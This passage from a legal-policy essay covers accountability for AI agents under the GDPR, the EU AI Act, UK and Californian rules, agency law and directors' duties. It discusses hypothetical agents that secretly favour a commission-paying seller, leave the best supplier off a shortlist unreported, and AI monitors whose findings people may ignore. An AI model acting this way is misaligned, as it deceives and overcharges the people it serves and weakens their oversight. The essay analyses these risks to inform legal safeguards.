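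The judges were also concerned about who held the information. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank generally could not because it did not know it. The ruling therefore places the duty to explain on the company that has the knowledge. In a February 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

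### What the SCHUFA judgment leaves open

The Court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Its conclusion rests on the factual finding that a poor score almost always led to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bank that refused 60 per cent of applicants with poor scores might fall outside the ruling. Even a refusal rate of 95 per cent would not show whether the bank simply follows the score or its staff investigate each applicant and usually reach the same conclusion. To find out, a court would need to look at cases in which the staff had information that contradicted the score.

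The Court also did not decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. It treated the scoring as fully automated, which nobody disputed, so it did not have to decide whether it would be enough for a bank employee to look at the score and approve the refusal. In guidance revised in 2018, European data protection regulators said that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An uninformed approval would fail that test, but the guidance does not bind the courts.

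The law firm TLT notes that the judgment did not settle whether SCHUFA can rely on any of the exceptions. The German court had doubted whether the national law on credit scoring was an adequate basis for an exception, because that law regulated how companies use scores but not how they produce them.

The ruling may matter for AI agents that draw up shortlists. Suppose the finance chief needs an accountant, and an agent ranks 200 applicants and shows her three. She interviews all three and chooses one, but no person considers the other 197. The case for treating their exclusion as an automated decision is arguably stronger than in SCHUFA, where a bank at least received each application. This is an inference from the judgment, which did not concern recruitment. The argument would not help the 197 packaging suppliers in the earlier example if they are companies, because Article 22 protects only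 individuals.

Article 22 itself may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The campaign group EDRi (2026) says these would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It still had to negotiate the final wording with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*). In mid-November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned.

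### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output. The Act mentions this risk particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

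An employer who gave this job to someone with no understanding of the subject would therefore probably break the rules. It is less clear whether the rules are broken when a competent person approves a recommendation without looking into it. Article 14 mainly concerns what the system enables her to do, and a well-designed screen can let her reject a shortlist but show her no reason to do so. Knowing about automation bias may not help her much either, since people in experiments misjudged AI advice even when they knew how accurate it was.

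Oversight is also difficult when the system is better at the task than the person overseeing it. *Governing AI Agents* cites an argument by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price that it is circular to rely on people to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance. This argument is strongest for tasks such as estimating the chance that a borrower will default. It is weaker when the person knows something the system doesn't, for example that an applicant spent a missing year of work caring for a parent.

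The Act comes closest to requiring an informed check for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. No similar rule applies to systems that rank job applicants or assess borrowers, although both are usually high-risk under the Act. An ordinary search for packaging suppliers is not classed as high-risk.

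These duties do not apply yet. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products as safety components from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reports that the change entered into force in July 2026. Until the duties apply, an employer in the EU that uses AI to filter applicants must comply with Article 22 but not with Article 14.

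### British and Californian rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a test of human involvement to the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The government can specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

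Suppose software at a delivery company lists 40 drivers for dismissal, and a manager approves the whole list in ten minutes. She has spent about 15 seconds on each driver, barely enough to read a name and a reason. Her involvement would probably not be meaningful, so UK law would treat the dismissals as automated. This would mainly require the company to tell the drivers about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. With these safeguards, the company may generally make automated decisions unless they rest on sensitive data such as health records.

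California banned firing decisions made by AI alone in September 2026. Such a ban can be easier to satisfy than a test of meaningful involvement, because the manager's approval means the AI technically did not act alone. Whether 15 seconds is enough depends on what else the law requires of the employer. If the manager had to look at evidence other than the AI's output, such as a driver's account of his late deliveries, she would have information that could change her mind. If she only had to sign, she could comply by rubber-stamping the whole list.

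Unlike a supplier left off a shortlist, a dismissed driver at least knows about the decision and has every reason to challenge it.

### What a human agent would owe the finance chief

If the finance chief had hired a person to find suppliers, the common law of agency would have given that person duties towards her. Noam Kolt sets out the main ones in *Governing AI Agents*, drawing on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. Several address the problems in the supplier search:

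- The agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to its duties. A human agent who discovered that a supplier had once sued her company under a former name would probably have to tell her.
- The agent must interpret instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants. Sometimes it must ask, for example if "reliable" could mean either punctual or financially sound.
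- The agent must be loyal. It may not take a benefit from a transaction it carries out for her, help the other side, or use her confidential information for its own or anyone else's purposes.
- The agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that she consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach her.

These duties do not automatically apply to an AI agent. Under the Restatement, only a person or an organisation with legal capacity can be an agent, so the software itself owes her none of them. The duty to disclose also depends on what the agent "knows", and Kolt notes that researchers still cannot reliably establish what an AI system knows or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. A court could perhaps avoid this problem by looking at what was in the files the system opened. The system's records could show that it had read about the lawsuit, even if nobody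 could tell why it left that out.

Kolt doubts that financial incentives would work on AI agents, both because money doesn't motivate software and because AI agents often fail through lack of competence. A commission would not stop a customer service agent from giving wrong information about an unfamiliar policy. Designers might be able to build an AI agent that pursues its own financial gain, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control.

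A company can use more AI agents to monitor the first one, but people may then relax their own checks because they trust the monitors. Even when a monitor finds a problem, someone still has to act on it, and switching off an agent that runs an important part of a business may be expensive. The vendor can pay damages, however, so the finance chief's company could write a duty to disclose commissions into its contract and claim compensation for a breach.

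### Whether software can do what legal duties do

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) proposes using agency law as a list of harms to avoid, then looking for technical ways to prevent them. Desai and Riedl think that many of these ways already exist. They consider it a mistake to ask how a legal system built for people would discipline software.

An AI agent usually acts through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request services from another. The service provider can require a password or proof of payment, limit the number of requests, and refuse any it chooses. An agent that tried to order a thousand pizzas would therefore need a valid account and a means of payment. Vendors also train models to refuse harmful requests. Desai and Riedl consider these controls arguably stronger than the threat of legal action against a human agent, because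 they can stop the action before it happens.

This works well for some problems of hidden action. The finance chief's company could set its payment system to reject any order above $50,000, however the agent interpreted its instructions. But barriers can fail, as the block on the Medicare portal did. They also do little about hidden knowledge. A spending limit or password would not reveal that the agent left out the best supplier, because the agent needs no permission to leave one out.

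Desai and Riedl accept part of this criticism. They say that current training, which aims to make models helpful, harmless and honest, does not address conflicts of interest between the user and the company behind the agent. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy a record player for under $450. The agent pays $350 for a model that another seller offers for $300, because the agent's company has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user can see that the price is under her limit, but not that she overpaid by $50.

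Desai and Riedl also point to OpenAI's February 2025 document on how its models should behave. Models were to follow the platform's instructions first, then those from the developer who built the product, then the user's. If a developer secretly told an AI agent to favour a certain shop, the AI would legally be closer to the developer's agent than the user's. Desai and Riedl therefore want vendors to train for loyalty as well, and to disclose whether an agent is acting on the user's behalf. They suggest legislators could offer some legal protection to companies that pass rigorous tests for conflicts of interest.

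They also propose that the agent explain itself before doing anything the user cannot reverse. Suppose a user asks an agent to get an urgent document to an office by 9 a.m. The agent could reply that it plans to use a $150 courier because she set no price limit, and she could then set one. An explanation would often help the finance chief too. If the agent told her it planned to exclude every firm without a published price list, she could correct the rule before it removed any suppliers. However, Desai and Riedl warn that an explanation may not match how the system reached its choice, and that a poor one can give people unjustified confidence.

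Desai and Riedl agree with Kolt that the law of human agents doesn't transfer directly to AI and that loyalty is a gap. They differ mainly over how much existing technology already solves. Desai and Riedl are also more worried about treating software as a legal person, because companies could then blame it for their own failures. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. A company may therefore have to honour what its AI agent tells customers, whether or not anyone at the company checked it.

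### Directors who rely on AI advice

Company directors regularly approve proposals they could not have prepared themselves, and the law lets them rely on others to a large extent. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also protects them when they rely on another person, if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's expert competence.

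An AI agent does not fit this wording well, because it is neither an employee nor, on an ordinary reading, a person. This rule might not protect directors who asked a chatbot whether to buy a rival company, though they could still argue that they had taken reasonable care. Directors probably more often rely on a report that an employee prepared with AI. If the finance chief recommends a supplier to the board based on her agent's one-page summary, the directors can point to her as the officer they relied on, even though she may know little more than they do about the other 197 suppliers.

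In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not studied the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that their decision was not an informed one. It also held that they could not rely on the talk as a report, because the chief executive himself was largely uninformed about the agreement. By the same reasoning, a board might not be protected if it relied on an officer who had only passed on an AI summary she did not understand. In practice the directors might not have to pay, because Delaware has since allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness.

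Australian law explicitly presumes that a director's reliance on an employee or expert is reasonable if the director acted in good faith and independently assessed the advice. In a 2011 case about the property group Centro, directors had approved accounts that wrongly classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and outside auditors had missed the error too. The court still found that the directors had breached their duties, because they knew enough about the company's debts to have noticed the error if they had read the accounts carefully.

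The Australian rule comes closest of these to testing whether the person who decides had information of her own. But it can only require directors to use what they know or could reasonably find out. The Centro directors had the accounts to check, while a director who reads a summary of three suppliers has nothing to show her that there was a fourth.

### Outside audits

Lawmakers have also turned to outside auditors, who can examine an AI company more closely than its customers can. Illinois's SB 315 provides for such audits. So does the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, though the Associated Press reports that it is voluntary. The results go to the public or a regulator and may never reach the person using the product. Even if the finance chief read that the vendor manages serious risks well, she would not know whether its agent favours suppliers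 that pay a commission. She would learn more from an audit of how often the agent leaves suitable suppliers off its shortlists.
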